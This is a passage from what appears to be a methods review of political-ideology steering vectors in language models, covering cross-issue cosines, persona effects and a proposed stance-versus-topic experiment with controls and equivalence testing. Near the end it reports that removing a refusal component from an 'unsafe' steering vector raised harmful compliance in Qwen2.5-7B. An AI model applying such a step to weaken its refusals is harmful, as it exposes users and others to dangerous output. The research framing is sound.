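
| Cosine between two issues | Cosine of the eight-issue vector with the ninth issue | What it implies about the mixed part |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.94 | Small: stance and topic nearly add up |
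| 0.5 | 0.67 | As long as the common part |
| 0.2 | 0.37 | Twice as long as the common part |
| 0.05 | 0.12 | More than four times as long |

If the values are middling, the model has a general left–right difference, but a vector for one issue reflects that issue as much as it reflects ideology. If the values are low, "ideology direction" is a misleading name for any of the vectors.

An average over all pairs of issues can hide clusters. Suppose there are four economic and four social issues, with cosines of 0.7 within each group and 0.1 between the groups. A vector from the seven issues other than taxes has a cosine of 0.53 with the direction for taxes, which suggests that the ideology direction transfers fairly well. But a vector from the four social issues alone has a cosine of only 0.11 with it, so most of the apparent transfer comes from the other economic issues. For this reason, it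 is worth holding out whole groups as well as single issues. For example, abortion and LGBTQ rights should be held out together because their subspaces overlapped in the conceptor study.

These cosines need the usual corrections for noise and for writers or formats that the issues share.

### Agreement among contrast pairs

The same problem arises within a single issue, because a vector averaged over many contrast pairs may fit some of them badly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) measures this fit as the average cosine between each pair's activation difference and the steering vector. Unlike the vector itself, this measure depends on how the texts are paired.

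Braun tested steering vectors on Llama 2-7B-Chat with 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and attitudes, including attitudes to politics. Braun built each vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others, measuring how far steering moved the model's preference between the two answers and on what share of questions it moved the preference the wrong way. Steering was more reliable on sets whose pairs agreed more closely, and on sets where the vector better separated the two kinds of answer.

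With political pairs, agreement would measure whether going from the right-wing text to the left-wing one changes the activation in the same way for every prompt. But agreement can look strong even when two issues have unrelated directions. Suppose half the pairs are about taxes and all differ by a vector $u$, and half are about abortion and all differ by an equally long vector $v$ at a right angle to $u$. The average vector then has a cosine of 0.71 with every pair's difference. Braun also computed cosines between individual pairs, which would distinguish the two issues because they would be 1 within an issue and 0 between issues.

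Low agreement can also have more than one cause. Braun read each activation at the answer, often the letter A or B. When the answer is a letter, each difference includes the difference between the two letters. If the matching answer is A about as often as B, this part cancels in the average but remains in each pair. A behaviour that changes the activation only slightly, but identically for every question, would then show low agreement and steer weakly. Braun concludes that a single linear direction is too simple for many behaviours. The results fit that explanation, but they also fit a weak signal under a lot of irrelevant variation. Repeating each question in several wordings would help to distinguish the two explanations, because a real shift specific to one question should remain when the question is reworded.

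Steering vectors for the same behaviour can point in quite different directions if they come from different prompt formats. In Braun's tests they still performed about equally well, and a behaviour that was easy to steer with one type of vector tended to be easy to steer with the others. Directions from two political issues could likewise have low cosine similarity and still work on each other's issue, so measuring the cosine can't replace the steering test.

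### Four kinds of left and right

Hu and colleagues came closest to an issue-by-issue comparison, with their separate definitions of left and right for four policy areas:

| Area | Left | Right | Examples of topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | Equality | Market | Jobs, taxes, banking |
| Diplomatic | Globe | Nation | Immigration, foreign policy |
| Civil | Liberty | Authority | Guns, abortion, free speech |
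| Society | Progress | Tradition | Religion, education, LGBTQ |

Their argument for four axes begins with real parties such as France's National Front, which is usually described as far right but supports economic policies that lean left. A model trained on such examples might associate some right-wing positions with left-wing ones, and a single left–right vector would then mix them up.

Hu and colleagues report a case of this confounding in Llama3-8B. At layer 8, the direction for equality, which is on the economic left, had a cosine of 0.85 with the direction for authority, which is on the civil right. If a single left-right axis covered both economic and civil issues, the cosine should have been negative. By layer 28 the cosine had fallen to −0.17, and they conclude that the later layers separate the two concepts.

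The 0.85 figure is weak evidence about how the model organises politics. The published heat map lists liberty, progress, authority and tradition, but not equality, so it is unclear which two directions the figure compares. The method also suits early layers poorly. It takes the direction along which the paired activations vary most, but Hu and colleagues report that the two sides' activations almost coincide in those layers. The largest variation there may come from something like length or phrasing, which would be much the same in every area.

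Another possible explanation is the wording of the data. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-4o lists of terms that define each side, and their examples include "regulation" for both economic equality and civil authority, so statements for the two would naturally resemble each other. A plot of layer 20 shows a matching pattern for the opposing positions, with pro-market statements mixed in among pro-liberty ones. The pattern may reflect a real theme, how much the state should control, more than a confusion in the model. That theme does not follow the American division between left and right.

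The value at layer 28 is more useful. If the authority direction is the opposite of the liberty direction, then −0.17 between equality and authority means 0.17 between equality and liberty, the two left-wing sides. That is about eleven standard deviations above the average for random vectors with 4,096 entries, so the areas share something. But under the additive model, the shared part would be only a sixth of the squared length, and a vector from economic texts would work only weakly on abortion.

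Hu and colleagues count such weak cosines between areas as a success, because they define disentangled vectors as those with high correlations within an area and low ones across areas. High correlations within an area are almost guaranteed, since its left and right vectors come from the same statements. The researchers also assume that the areas don't overlap, so their design would treat a strong link between economic and civil stances as a failure to disentangle rather than a discovery.

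They also tested probes trained on a single area against a probe trained on left and right in general, using statements from two political quizzes. The general probe did worse on these new statements, while the area probes stayed accurate. One of the quizzes belongs to the Eight Values scheme, which also supplied the definitions of left and right, and this may have helped. In part of the comparison, each area probe classified statements from all four areas. If a probe trained only on economic statements does well there, that supports a shared direction, because it wasn't trained on the other three areas.

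Accuracy was lowest on civil issues in all eight models, at 0.92 in Llama3-8B against 0.97 to 0.99 elsewhere. One reason may be that "liberty" is ambiguous on issues such as guns.

None of the steering experiments applied a vector from one area to an issue in another. In the main example, Mistral-7B generated text questioning whether inheritance is a legitimate form of wealth when steered with a vector for economic equality, and text enthusiastically approving of it when steered with the opposite vector. Inheritance is close to taxes, so this is an easy case. Steering failed in some discussions, such as those of healthcare, which is not among the study's 17 topics and is therefore something like a held-out issue. Hu and colleagues suspect that the American news in their data caused the failure, because a market-based system is normal in the United States but a right-wing idea in much of Europe.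 What counts as left or right on healthcare may therefore depend on the country, and no vector from American news could fix that.

### One direction in several tasks

In a 2025 conference paper, Zhang kept a single liberal–conservative direction and varied the task. The direction came from prompts that named a member of Congress but no issue. Zhang used it to steer three models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, while they judged whether 240 statements leaned liberal or conservative. A language model had written the statements in the names of 40 lawmakers, on six issues including abortion and military aid to Ukraine.

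LLaMA-2 labelled most of the statements conservative when Zhang steered it left, and labelled most of the same statements liberal when steered right. This would happen if the model labels statements relative to a position of its own and the steering vector moves that position.

| Model | Correlation between strength and average label, over five numbers of heads |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | −0.72 to −0.99 |
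| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.67 to −0.99 at four settings, 0.35 at the other |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 0.43 to 0.94 at four settings, −0.55 at the other |

Zhang interprets a negative correlation as the pattern seen in LLaMA-2. The paper's stated scoring (liberal as 2, conservative as −2) would reverse the signs, but Zhang's interpretation matches the published diagram of LLaMA-2's labels. Each correlation uses only seven averages, one for each steering strength, so a value near −1 indicates a steady trend but not necessarily a large one.

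LLaMA-3.1 mostly did the opposite, calling more statements liberal when steered left. Zhang suggests that this model represents its own ideology and the bias it detects along the same axis. Alternatively, the vector may just make the word "liberal" more likely. That can't explain LLaMA-2, which called more statements "conservative" when steered left, so in that model at least, the direction affects more than word choice: it affects the model's judgement.

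The paper's case for several partly separate ideological subspaces rests mainly on the weak results in the simulated vote. With a conservative persona, LLaMA-3.1 shifted as expected and Qwen hardly moved. LLaMA-2 predicted more votes for Biden when steered to the right. But the prompt asked whom a liberal or a conservative would vote for, and the answer began "The person would most likely vote for". A committed Republican would also say that a liberal would vote for Biden. Steering could therefore change a model's own stance without changing its answer, so much of the failure to shift is weak evidence for separate subspaces. Asking for a vote without a persona would be a better test.

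Rewriting showed clearer transfer, although Zhang tested it only in LLaMA-2. When the model was steered left or right, GPT-5 rated its supposedly neutral rewrites as further in that direction. Like the labels, these ratings are pooled over the six issues, so they could shift overall even if steering had no effect on one issue.

### From text to images

In the 2026 thesis, Zhang tested the direction on images. Qwen3-VL converts patches of an image into activations that pass through the same layers as words, so Zhang trained the probes on lawmakers' names and then used them to score image patches. On 550 official portraits of members of Congress, the average score had a correlation of 0.54 with the member's DW-NOMINATE score. On 1,367 pictures that members had posted on Twitter, with scores averaged by member, the correlation was 0.58.

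Face recognition could account for much of this, since the portraits show members of the same Congress whose names were used to train the probes. Zhang accepts this possibility but replies that the model would still place a recognised face on the same axis as a name. Portraits also show age and gender, which could partly predict party even if the model recognised no one.

Zhang then scored 25,000 everyday photographs. City crowds, public transport and Pride symbols scored as liberal, and cattle, cowboys and petrol stations as conservative. Zhang treats these patterns as suggestive, not as measurements. They complicate the idea of one direction that serves every issue, because a photograph of cattle contains no political stance. The direction may be so general partly because it includes cultural associations, which are subject matter. A vector that contains them could shift the model's stance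 on every issue and also make it write more about farms.

Steering the image generator Janus-Pro gave a similar impression, though only in examples. For the prompt "A politician", steering left softened the face and steering right made it stern. At a much higher strength, steering left put Hillary Clinton in a Zhongshan suit, the high-collared jacket often called a Mao suit. The suit is associated with Chinese communism rather than the left in the US Congress, so even the general part of the direction may change its meaning at higher strengths.

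### When a prompt sets the viewpoint

A direction can also depend on whose viewpoint the model writes from. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) told Llama 3.1 8B to respond as a liberal Democrat or as a conservative Republican. Under each instruction, they used the activations for pairs of opposite words to build 33 axes, such as liberal–conservative and good–bad, and compared the angles between the axes.

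Without an instruction, the liberal–conservative axis was nearly orthogonal to the good–bad axis. Under the liberal persona, "liberal" moved towards "good", with a cosine of 0.39. Under the conservative persona, "conservative" moved towards "good" instead, and the cosine was −0.47. Other changes were subtler. For example, "hard", as opposed to "soft", had a cosine of 0.39 with "conservative" under the conservative persona but only 0.08 under the liberal one. The differences between the two personas were similar in all eight models tested, which had 4 to 70 billion parameters. The average correlation between models was 0.84.

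These figures limit how similar the two versions of the liberal–conservative axis can be. If the good–bad axis itself stayed in place, vectors with cosines of 0.39 and −0.47 to it can have a cosine of at most

$$0.39\times(-0.47)+\sqrt{(1-0.39^2)(1-0.47^2)}\approx0.63$$

with each other. An ideology vector extracted under one persona could therefore be a mediocre match for the model's ideology axis under the other, even with every issue held constant. Outcry's vector, made from an anarchist and a reformist persona, might likewise fit poorly once a user's prompt sets a third viewpoint.

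The new angles helped predict the model's behaviour. Kozlowski and colleagues steered along one axis, such as soft–hard, and measured the effect on how the model rated words along another, such as good–bad. Cosines between the axes predicted these side effects best when taken under the same persona, with correlations of 0.59 for the liberal persona and 0.74 for the conservative one. Cosines from the opposite persona still gave correlations of 0.44 and 0.57, so the geometry stays largely the same across personas.

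These results concern the words "liberal" and "conservative", and a persona may change which label is good without changing what the labels stand for. Kozlowski and colleagues tested issues more directly. They trained probes for truth and for moral acceptability on uncontroversial sentences, then applied them to disputed claims on subjects such as climate change and election fraud, and to disputed actions on subjects such as abortion, guns and labour unions. Under the conservative persona, all three kinds of truth probe classified the typical claim that liberals endorse as untrue. Without a persona, they had classified most of these claims as true. A one-sentence instruction that mentioned no issue had therefore shifted the model's internal assessment of many of these claims at once. But even under the conservative persona, many claims that conservatives endorse were still classified as untrue,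 and the model rarely denied that climate change is real.

### One axis or several

The best argument for a single axis is that cues naming no issue can shift a model's stance on many issues. A lawmaker's name and the words "conservative Republican" mention no issue, yet directions learned from such names change essays, labels and rewrites, and the persona instruction changes how the model represents dozens of disputed claims. If an American writer's view on guns usually predicts their view on taxes, tracking one variable for both makes the next word much easier to predict. A bundle of separate directions remains possible, because a name could activate nine stances at once, but the model would need some way of keeping them consistent, and a shared direction is the simplest one.

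Those who favour several axes can point out that a single left–right variable isn't enough for a model to continue speeches by people who mix left-wing and right-wing views, such as a socially conservative trade unionist or a libertarian who wants low taxes and legal abortion. The small cosine at layer 28 in Hu and colleagues' study fits this reading, and so does the trouble with healthcare. The weak results on voting add little, given how the question was asked.

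The two readings are largely compatible. In the equation $d_k=g+u_k$, the first reading is that $g$ is not zero, and the second is that the $u_k$ are not zero. Both are probably true of the models studied so far, most of which have 7 or 8 billion parameters. The relative lengths of $g$ and the $u_k$ are unknown. None of these studies has published the full set of cosines between single issues or deliberately held out an issue and steered on it, so for now there is only enough evidence to call a vector made from texts about taxes a tax vector.

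Writers who disagree with their party on some issues would make the best test material, because their texts separate positions that American parties tie together. A researcher could extract a tax direction from texts chosen so that half the authors on each side of the tax question favour legal abortion, which would leave the two views uncorrelated in the sample. If using that direction to move the model left on tax also moved it left on abortion, the link would have to come from the model itself.

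## How to test separation on the model's output

Adding a vector could change what the replies are about, whether the vector represents a general ideology or only a stance on taxes. Neither a cosine nor a handful of published replies can rule that out. Kim and colleagues scored stance at many strengths, and Tam tried non-political prompts, but neither scored topic. The experiment below scores both stance and topic, using the minimum wage as an example, and adds the comparisons needed to interpret the scores.

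### Prompts, vectors and strengths

The researcher needs a model with public weights, a stance vector for the minimum wage and a topic vector made from separate, neutral texts.

The test prompts should not have been used to find either vector. One set contains 200 varied questions about the minimum wage, and the other contains 200 prompts unrelated to it. Some of the unrelated prompts are requests for a bread recipe or advice on a car. Others are open questions that could involve politics but need not, such as what makes a town good to live in.

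Both sets are necessary because, as *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* points out, a side effect can only show up where the affected behaviour can appear. Replies about the minimum wage already spend most of their sentences on it, so the share of sentences about it can fall but hardly rise. Bread recipes don't normally mention the minimum wage, so their share can only rise.

For each vector, that paper first found the widest range of strengths at which the text did not degenerate. It then took five evenly spaced strengths from that range and generated four replies per prompt at each strength. Here the five could be full and half strength in each direction, plus zero. The researcher should choose the range on separate prompts and let the replies run to a few hundred words, so they are long enough to drift.

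The paper summarises each effect as the slope of a straight line through the scores at the five strengths. A slope misses any change that is the same in both directions. If the replies spend 90% of their sentences on the minimum wage without steering and 80% at both extremes, the slope is zero. The researcher should also compare the score at each strength with the score without steering.

### Controls

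Almost any vector changes a reply if it is long enough, so the experiment needs random vectors of the same length for comparison. Twenty is a reasonable number, because if the stance vector were no different from them, it would have only a 1 in 21 chance of moving the stance further than all 20.

*Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) shows why one random control isn't enough. Chawla and Dhiman made a chatbot character more guarded towards a friend, which is an interpersonal stance rather than a political one, by changing a single neuron (one entry inside an MLP) in the small model Qwen3.5-4B. Three language models rated the character's distance from 1 to 5, and their average ratings were 1.08 to 1.17 without steering and 2.58 to 2.96 with it. Changing each of three random neurons in the same layer just as strongly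 gave averages from 1.17 to 2.00. The random neuron with the largest effect produced between about two fifths and half of the chosen neuron's increase, depending on the rater, while the one with the smallest effect produced far less.

SteerCheck also uses vectors from shuffled labels, a stricter control because they still reflect the texts' vocabulary and format. The researcher scales each one to the length of the stance vector. If ten such vectors change the topic as much as the stance vector does, the change probably comes from the texts' subject matter or format, not from the stance.

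The last control is to give the model an instruction, such as "You support raising the minimum wage", without steering. Arguing for one side naturally changes which facts a reply covers, and this control measures by how much. The comparison is fair when the steering strength is set so that the vector shifts the stance as far as the instruction does. If the instruction lowers the share of sentences about the minimum wage by 4 percentage points and the vector lowers it by 5, the vector adds little to the normal effect of taking a side. If the vector lowers it by 20 points, taking a side doesn't explain the whole drop.

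Someone who only wants the model to argue the other side may do better with a prompt than with steering, whatever the angle between the ideology and topic vectors. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods for putting a given concept into replies by Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. On a scale from 0 to 2, prompting averaged 0.894 and steering with the difference of means averaged 0.239. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) found that no activation steering method it tested had a stronger intended effect than a prompt without also having larger side effects.

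The whole experiment takes about 30,000 replies, with one reply per prompt for each random and shuffled vector and four per prompt for everything else. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* generated about 128,000 replies per model.

### Scoring the replies

Each reply gets four separate scores:

| Score | What the rater decides |
|---|---|
| Stance | How far the reply favours or opposes a higher minimum wage, from −3 to 3 |
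| Topic share | What percentage of its sentences discuss the minimum wage |
| Engagement | Whether it takes a side, or instead hedges, lists views or declines |
| Fluency | How well it reads, from 0 to 2 |

For the unrelated prompts, the rater should also count sentences about politics in general, because a stance vector could make the model write about unions or taxes without mentioning the minimum wage.

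Wu and colleagues score the concept, the reply's relevance to the instruction and its fluency, each from 0 to 2, and combine them with a harmonic mean. The combined score works for ranking methods, but it doesn't show whether a reply stayed on its subject. A reply with scores of 2, 1 and 2 gets the same combined score, 1.5, as one with 1, 2 and 2, although only the first drifted from its subject. Their separate scores show that relevance to the instruction fell steadily with every method as steering became stronger.

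A program should remove all labels and shuffle the replies before the rater sees them, as Chawla and Dhiman did. Asking for each score in a separate request also helps, because a rater who has just called a reply one-sided may judge its relevance differently.

Engagement needs its own score because a rater who scores only distance can mistake a model that has stopped answering for one that has changed its stance. When a friend asked Chawla and Dhiman's steered character what 9 times 6 was, it sometimes replied "Who cares about math". It gave the right answer in one of three trials at the standard strength, compared with three of three without steering and eight of nine when random neurons were steered. Every number it did give was correct, so it could still multiply.

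Neutral replies can also disappear, as they did in the conceptor experiment, so the researcher should compare replies prompt by prompt. Suppose steering turns 100 neutral replies and 10 opposed replies into replies in favour. The average stance would rise a lot, but the model would have changed sides on only 10 prompts.

### When the rater makes mistakes

Random mistakes by an automatic rater make effects look smaller. If a rater recognises 85% of the sentences that discuss the minimum wage and wrongly counts 15% of the others, the measured change in topic share is $0.85-0.15=0.7$ times the true change, so a true fall of 20 points looks like 14. Such mistakes in the stance score make steering look weaker than it is, but in the topic score they make the topic look more stable, which biases the test towards finding separation.

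Mistakes that depend on the steering are harder to correct. Tam's vector changed whom the model quoted on repealing Obamacare even when both replies opposed repeal. A rater who judges by the names of senators and think tanks would wrongly report that the model had changed sides, and two raters who made this same mistake could agree perfectly. Chawla and Dhiman found that two of their raters gave identical distance scores to 256 of 324 replies, but they treat this as a check on consistency, not as independent confirmation. In their blind comparison, a human reviewer judged the steered reply more distant when there was a noticeable difference, but found many pairs about the same.

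People should therefore rate a sample from every condition, perhaps 100 steered and 100 unsteered replies, so that the researcher can estimate the automatic rater's errors in each condition. Kim and colleagues' check against human ratings used 21 essays in all, too few to estimate errors by condition. The researcher can also rewrite some replies to argue the opposite side in the same style and with the same sources. If the stance score doesn't change sign, the rater is responding to style.

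### Filling in the table of effects

The main results fit into a two-by-two table, shown here with invented numbers. Stance and topic share are measured on different scales. To make them comparable, each figure in brackets is the change divided by the standard deviation among unsteered replies, assumed to be 1.5 points for stance and 20 for topic share.

| Intervention | Change in stance | Change in topic share |
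|---|---|---|
| Add the stance vector | +1.2 points (0.80) | −2 points (−0.10) |
| Subtract the topic vector | +0.15 points (0.10) | −40 points (−2.00) |

Selectivity is the intended effect divided by the sum of the unintended effects. It is $0.80/0.10=8$ for the stance vector and $2.00/0.10=20$ for the topic vector. These values depend on which unintended effects the researcher counts. If the stance vector also raised engagement by 0.50 standard deviations and the researcher counted that effect, its selectivity would drop to $0.80/0.60$, or about 1.3.

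The ratio is also unstable when the side effect is small. If the true fall in topic share were 4.9 points instead of 2, the stance vector's selectivity would be 3.3 before counting engagement. If the topic didn't change at all, the selectivity would be infinite. A selectivity of 8 therefore means little without a range of plausible values.

Both rows are necessary because the effect of steering one behaviour on another often differs from the effect in reverse. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steering Gemma-3-4B to be more thorough made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it to disclose more uncertainty made it less thorough. The two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of the behaviour pairs where both were significant. The cosine between vectors explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best alternative similarity measure explained 23%.

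To measure the topic vector's effect on stance, the researcher should subtract the vector at a strength where most replies still discuss the minimum wage. If a reply no longer discusses the minimum wage, it cannot take a side on it, and its stance score will move towards zero for that reason alone.

### Showing that the topic stayed the same

Take the fall of 2 points in topic share from the invented table. Suppose that it is an average over 200 prompts and that the differences between steered and unsteered replies have a standard deviation of 25 points. The standard error is then

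$$\frac{25}{\sqrt{200}}\approx1.77.$$

The fall is 1.13 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.26, so the change in topic is not statistically significant. But the 90% confidence interval is $-2\pm1.65\times1.77$, or −4.9 to +0.9, so the data are also compatible with a fall of nearly 5 points.

A real change is less likely to be statistically significant in a small experiment. With 20 prompts and the same spread, the standard error would be 5.6 points, so even a 10-point fall would not be significant. "No significant change" should therefore not count as evidence of separation, because a researcher could get that result just by using fewer prompts.

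Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. Before the experiment, the researcher chooses the largest change that would be too small to matter, say 3 points in either direction. One test then tries to reject the hypothesis that the topic share really fell by 3 points or more, and another tries to reject a rise of 3 points or more. If both succeed at the 5% level, the researcher can claim that any change is smaller than 3 points. This happens exactly when the 90% interval lies entirely between −3 and +3. (The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error at one end.)

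In the example, the interval rules out a rise of 3 points but not a fall of 3 points, so the experiment doesn't show equivalence. It doesn't show that the topic changed either, so the right conclusion is that 200 prompts were too few. With 200 prompts and this spread, the interval extends 2.9 points on each side of the average, so the experiment could have shown equivalence only if the observed change had been within 0.1 points of zero. If steering had no effect on topic, about 600 prompts would give an 80% chance of showing equivalence.

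More replies per prompt can also narrow the interval, but only by averaging out random differences between replies to the same prompt, so four replies to one prompt don't count as four prompts. Comparing two batches of unsteered replies would show how much of the 25-point spread arises without steering.

The limit needs a justification. It could be a fraction of the change that the plain instruction produces, or the smallest change that readers notice. It should also be adjusted for rater error. The rater in the earlier example would measure a true change of 3 points as 2.1, so with a limit of 3 points, the measured interval would have to lie within 2.1 points of zero.

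An average can also meet the limit while a few replies change completely. If 6 of 200 bread recipes turned into essays about wages, the average topic share would rise by only 3 percentage points, but the change would matter to a user who asked for one of those recipes. The researcher should therefore also report how many replies changed subject.

When Chawla and Dhiman steered their character towards warmth, its average distance was 1.39 to 1.55, close to the unsteered 1.52 to 1.65, but they note that this isn't an equivalence test. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* is less strict and sets every non-significant effect to zero. Its experiment could detect effects only down to 0.10 to 0.12 on a four-point scale, so a zero in its results means only that the effect is probably smaller than that.

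### Consistency across prompts

Two steering vectors may have the same average effect even if the effect of one varies from prompt to prompt. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, measured this variation with 128 general instructions. For each instruction, they subtracted the text embedding of the unsteered reply from that of the steered reply. The average cosine between these differences shows how consistently steering changes the meaning. They also had a language model name the most prominent concept that steering introduced into each reply, and compared the embeddings of those names.

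Hiramatsu and colleagues tested difference-of-means vectors for medical research text and for unsafe replies, in two models at two layers each. In seven of these eight cases, the similarity between the named concepts was only 0.14 to 0.24. One medical vector introduced subjects as varied as immune signalling, mouse models and fuel consumption in heavy traffic. They then trained a small sparse autoencoder on differences between activations, and it split each vector into narrower components. After filtering, the components' average similarity was 0.29 to 0.55.

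The remaining case, an "unsafe" vector that scored 0.50, is the most instructive for stance and topic. The explanation given was that the vector mostly represented cyberattacks, and it was consistent because it kept introducing that subject.

A good left-wing vector should make a reply about wages favour an increase and a reply about guns favour stricter laws. These changes have little meaning in common, so high consistency in meaning is not evidence that a stance vector works well. A better measure is the share of prompts on which the stance moves the intended way. The embedding measure is more useful for detecting unwanted topic changes, since a high score on recipes and car advice would suggest that the vector is inserting a topic.

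Hiramatsu and colleagues describe their components as independent in behaviour. They tested whether the components have distinguishable effects, and they do not claim that the components are orthogonal.

### Removing the topic

The controls show whether the stance vector changes the topic, but not whether its effect depends on the topic direction. A removal test checks for that dependence. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) explains that if a single direction controls a behaviour, adding that direction should produce the behaviour, and removing it from the activations should suppress the behaviour.

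In the simplest version, the researcher projects the unit-length topic direction $u$ out of the stance vector $v$, as Xenos and colleagues did to correct their skewed vector, then scales the result, $v'$, to the length of $v$ and repeats the experiment. As a control, the researcher does the same calculation but removes an equally large component of $v$ along some other direction.

Removing a component can make a vector stronger. Hiramatsu and colleagues found that in three of four cases their "unsafe" vector made models no more willing to comply with harmful requests than they were without steering. The vector contained a component for rejecting such requests. Removing it raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on StrongREJECT, a test of harmful compliance, from 0.057 to 0.352 at the earlier of two layers. In Llama3.1-8B the score rose from 0.014 to 0.084 at the earlier layer, but hardly changed at the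 later one. With Kuli's emotion vectors, however, removing the component they shared destroyed most of the anger effect. Removing a component from a political vector could therefore strengthen or weaken its effect.

This test is least informative when $v$ and $u$ are nearly orthogonal, which is when the geometric case for separation looks strongest. If the cosine between $v$ and $u$ is 0.02, then $v'$ has a cosine of 0.9998 with $v$. The two vectors will produce practically the same replies, so the stance effect will survive regardless of how later layers use the vector. Even at a cosine of 0.3, $v'$ still has a cosine of 0.95 with $v$.

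Erasing the topic from the activations is a bigger intervention. It replaces each activation $h$ with $h-u\,(u\cdot h)$, where $u$ is the unit vector pointing from the average activation on unrelated text to the average on the topic. The whole difference between the two averages lies along $u$, so erasing it makes them equal, and no linear probe can then give the two groups different average scores. The erasure has to cover both the prompt and the reply, and it has to be repeated at every later layer with that layer's own topic direction. Otherwise, attention heads could copy the topic back from the words "minimum wage" in the question. Separating several topics from one another takes several directions.

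The researcher then compares steered and unsteered replies, both with the topic erased. The possible results have quite different meanings:

| What happens | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Projection leaves the stance effect and removes the change in topic | The overlap with $u$ caused the side effect, and the stance effect doesn't need it |
| Projection leaves both effects | The change in topic comes about through other directions or later computation |
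| Projection weakens the stance effect more than the control does | The vector changes the stance partly through the topic |
| Erasure lowers topic share, but the stance effect survives in replies still on the subject | Stance steering doesn't depend on the erased information |
| Erasure changes neither topic nor stance | The model gets the topic from elsewhere, so the test is uninformative |
| Erasure removes both | Stance steering needs the topic information, or the replies no longer have a subject to take a side on |

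The researcher can decide between the two readings in the last row by measuring the probabilities of two fixed continuations, one for and one against a higher minimum wage. Both mention the subject, so the model doesn't have to supply it. If steering still changes their relative probability, it still affects stance, and only the subject was missing.

### What questionnaires miss

Several studies measure political effects with questionnaires instead of free text. A questionnaire can't test whether the model stays on topic, because each statement sets the topic of the answer. Its statements can also be too similar to the data used to build the vector. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026), a study of steering in several languages, makes its contrast pairs from Political Compass statements and measures political bias with the same questionnaire. If the same statements are used for both, a change in score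 may not carry over to new questions.

In *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues steered models with emotion vectors and tested them on the Wahl-O-Mat, a German questionnaire that matches voters with parties. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, positive emotions moved answers on individual policies to the left and negative emotions moved them to the right. The ranking of the parties did not change in any of the 84 steered conditions. They conclude that the bias affects concrete policy positions but not partisan identity.

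Part of that contrast could arise because a ranking can stay the same when some answers change. Suppose a model agrees with one party on 26 of 38 statements and with a second party on 18. If steering moves three answers from the first party's position to the second's, the totals become 23 and 21, and the first party still ranks higher. The leftward shift may also reflect a greater tendency to agree with statements in general. Asking about each policy in two opposite wordings would show whether it does.

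For the other two models in the audit, Qwen-2.5-7B's answers did not change on 89% of the statements, and Gemma-2-9B's did not change on 95%. An unchanged answer can hide a large internal change. For example, if the probability of "agree" falls from 0.95 to 0.60, "agree" is still the most likely answer. Recording the probabilities would reveal the fall.

Hollbeck and colleagues also made a vector for the contrast between duty-based and outcome-based moral reasoning. In Mistral, it changed answers to moral scenarios as intended, but the effect did not carry over to either of their political tests. In Gemma, it had no effect even on the moral scenarios. A vector that does nothing would pass every test for side effects, so the intended effect has to be tested first. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* steered only with the vectors that passed such a test, which were 47 to 52 of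 its 67, depending on the model.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) measured side effects more broadly in *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark that began in 2025 as SteeringControl. They steered models to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less bias, and tracked how other behaviours changed. For political views, they presented left-leaning and right-leaning opinions and recorded how often the model agreed with the left-leaning one. Steering against hallucination shifted this figure by between 25% towards the right and 28% towards the left, depending on the model. A vector with no political purpose can therefore change political answers considerably, and the direction of the change in one model doesn't predict the direction in another.

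Random answering could account for some shifts to the right. Siu and colleagues note that language models tend to lean left before steering. If a model picked the left-leaning opinion 80% of the time and steering damaged it until it chose at random, its score would fall to 50%, which would look like a 30-point move to the right. Random answering can't explain a move further left. Presenting each pair in both orders and checking whether the model picks the same opinion would show how much of the answering is random.

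The side effects are summarised as the root mean square of the changes on all the other datasets, which can hide a large political effect. If political answers moved by 28 points and 15 other measures stayed the same, this figure would be $28/\sqrt{16}$, or 7 points.

Siu and colleagues' standard settings also exclude any combination of layer and strength that changes the model's predictions too much on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, side effects often more than doubled when they steered refusal or hallucination. A researcher who tunes a stance vector this way and then tests it on bread recipes has already selected, in part, for few side effects. They also tried a gate like Outcry's, based on the prompt's activations. It reduced side effects compared with unfiltered steering but did not eliminate them, and it switched on too often on the bias tasks.

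Questionnaires are still useful alongside free text because they take little effort to run and their answers are easy to compare. After each forced choice, the researcher can ask the same steered model to write a few paragraphs on the same policy and give those paragraphs to the blind raters. If the model selects "agree" on a higher minimum wage and then argues against it, the vector has changed how the model fills in questionnaires more than it has changed the model's stance.
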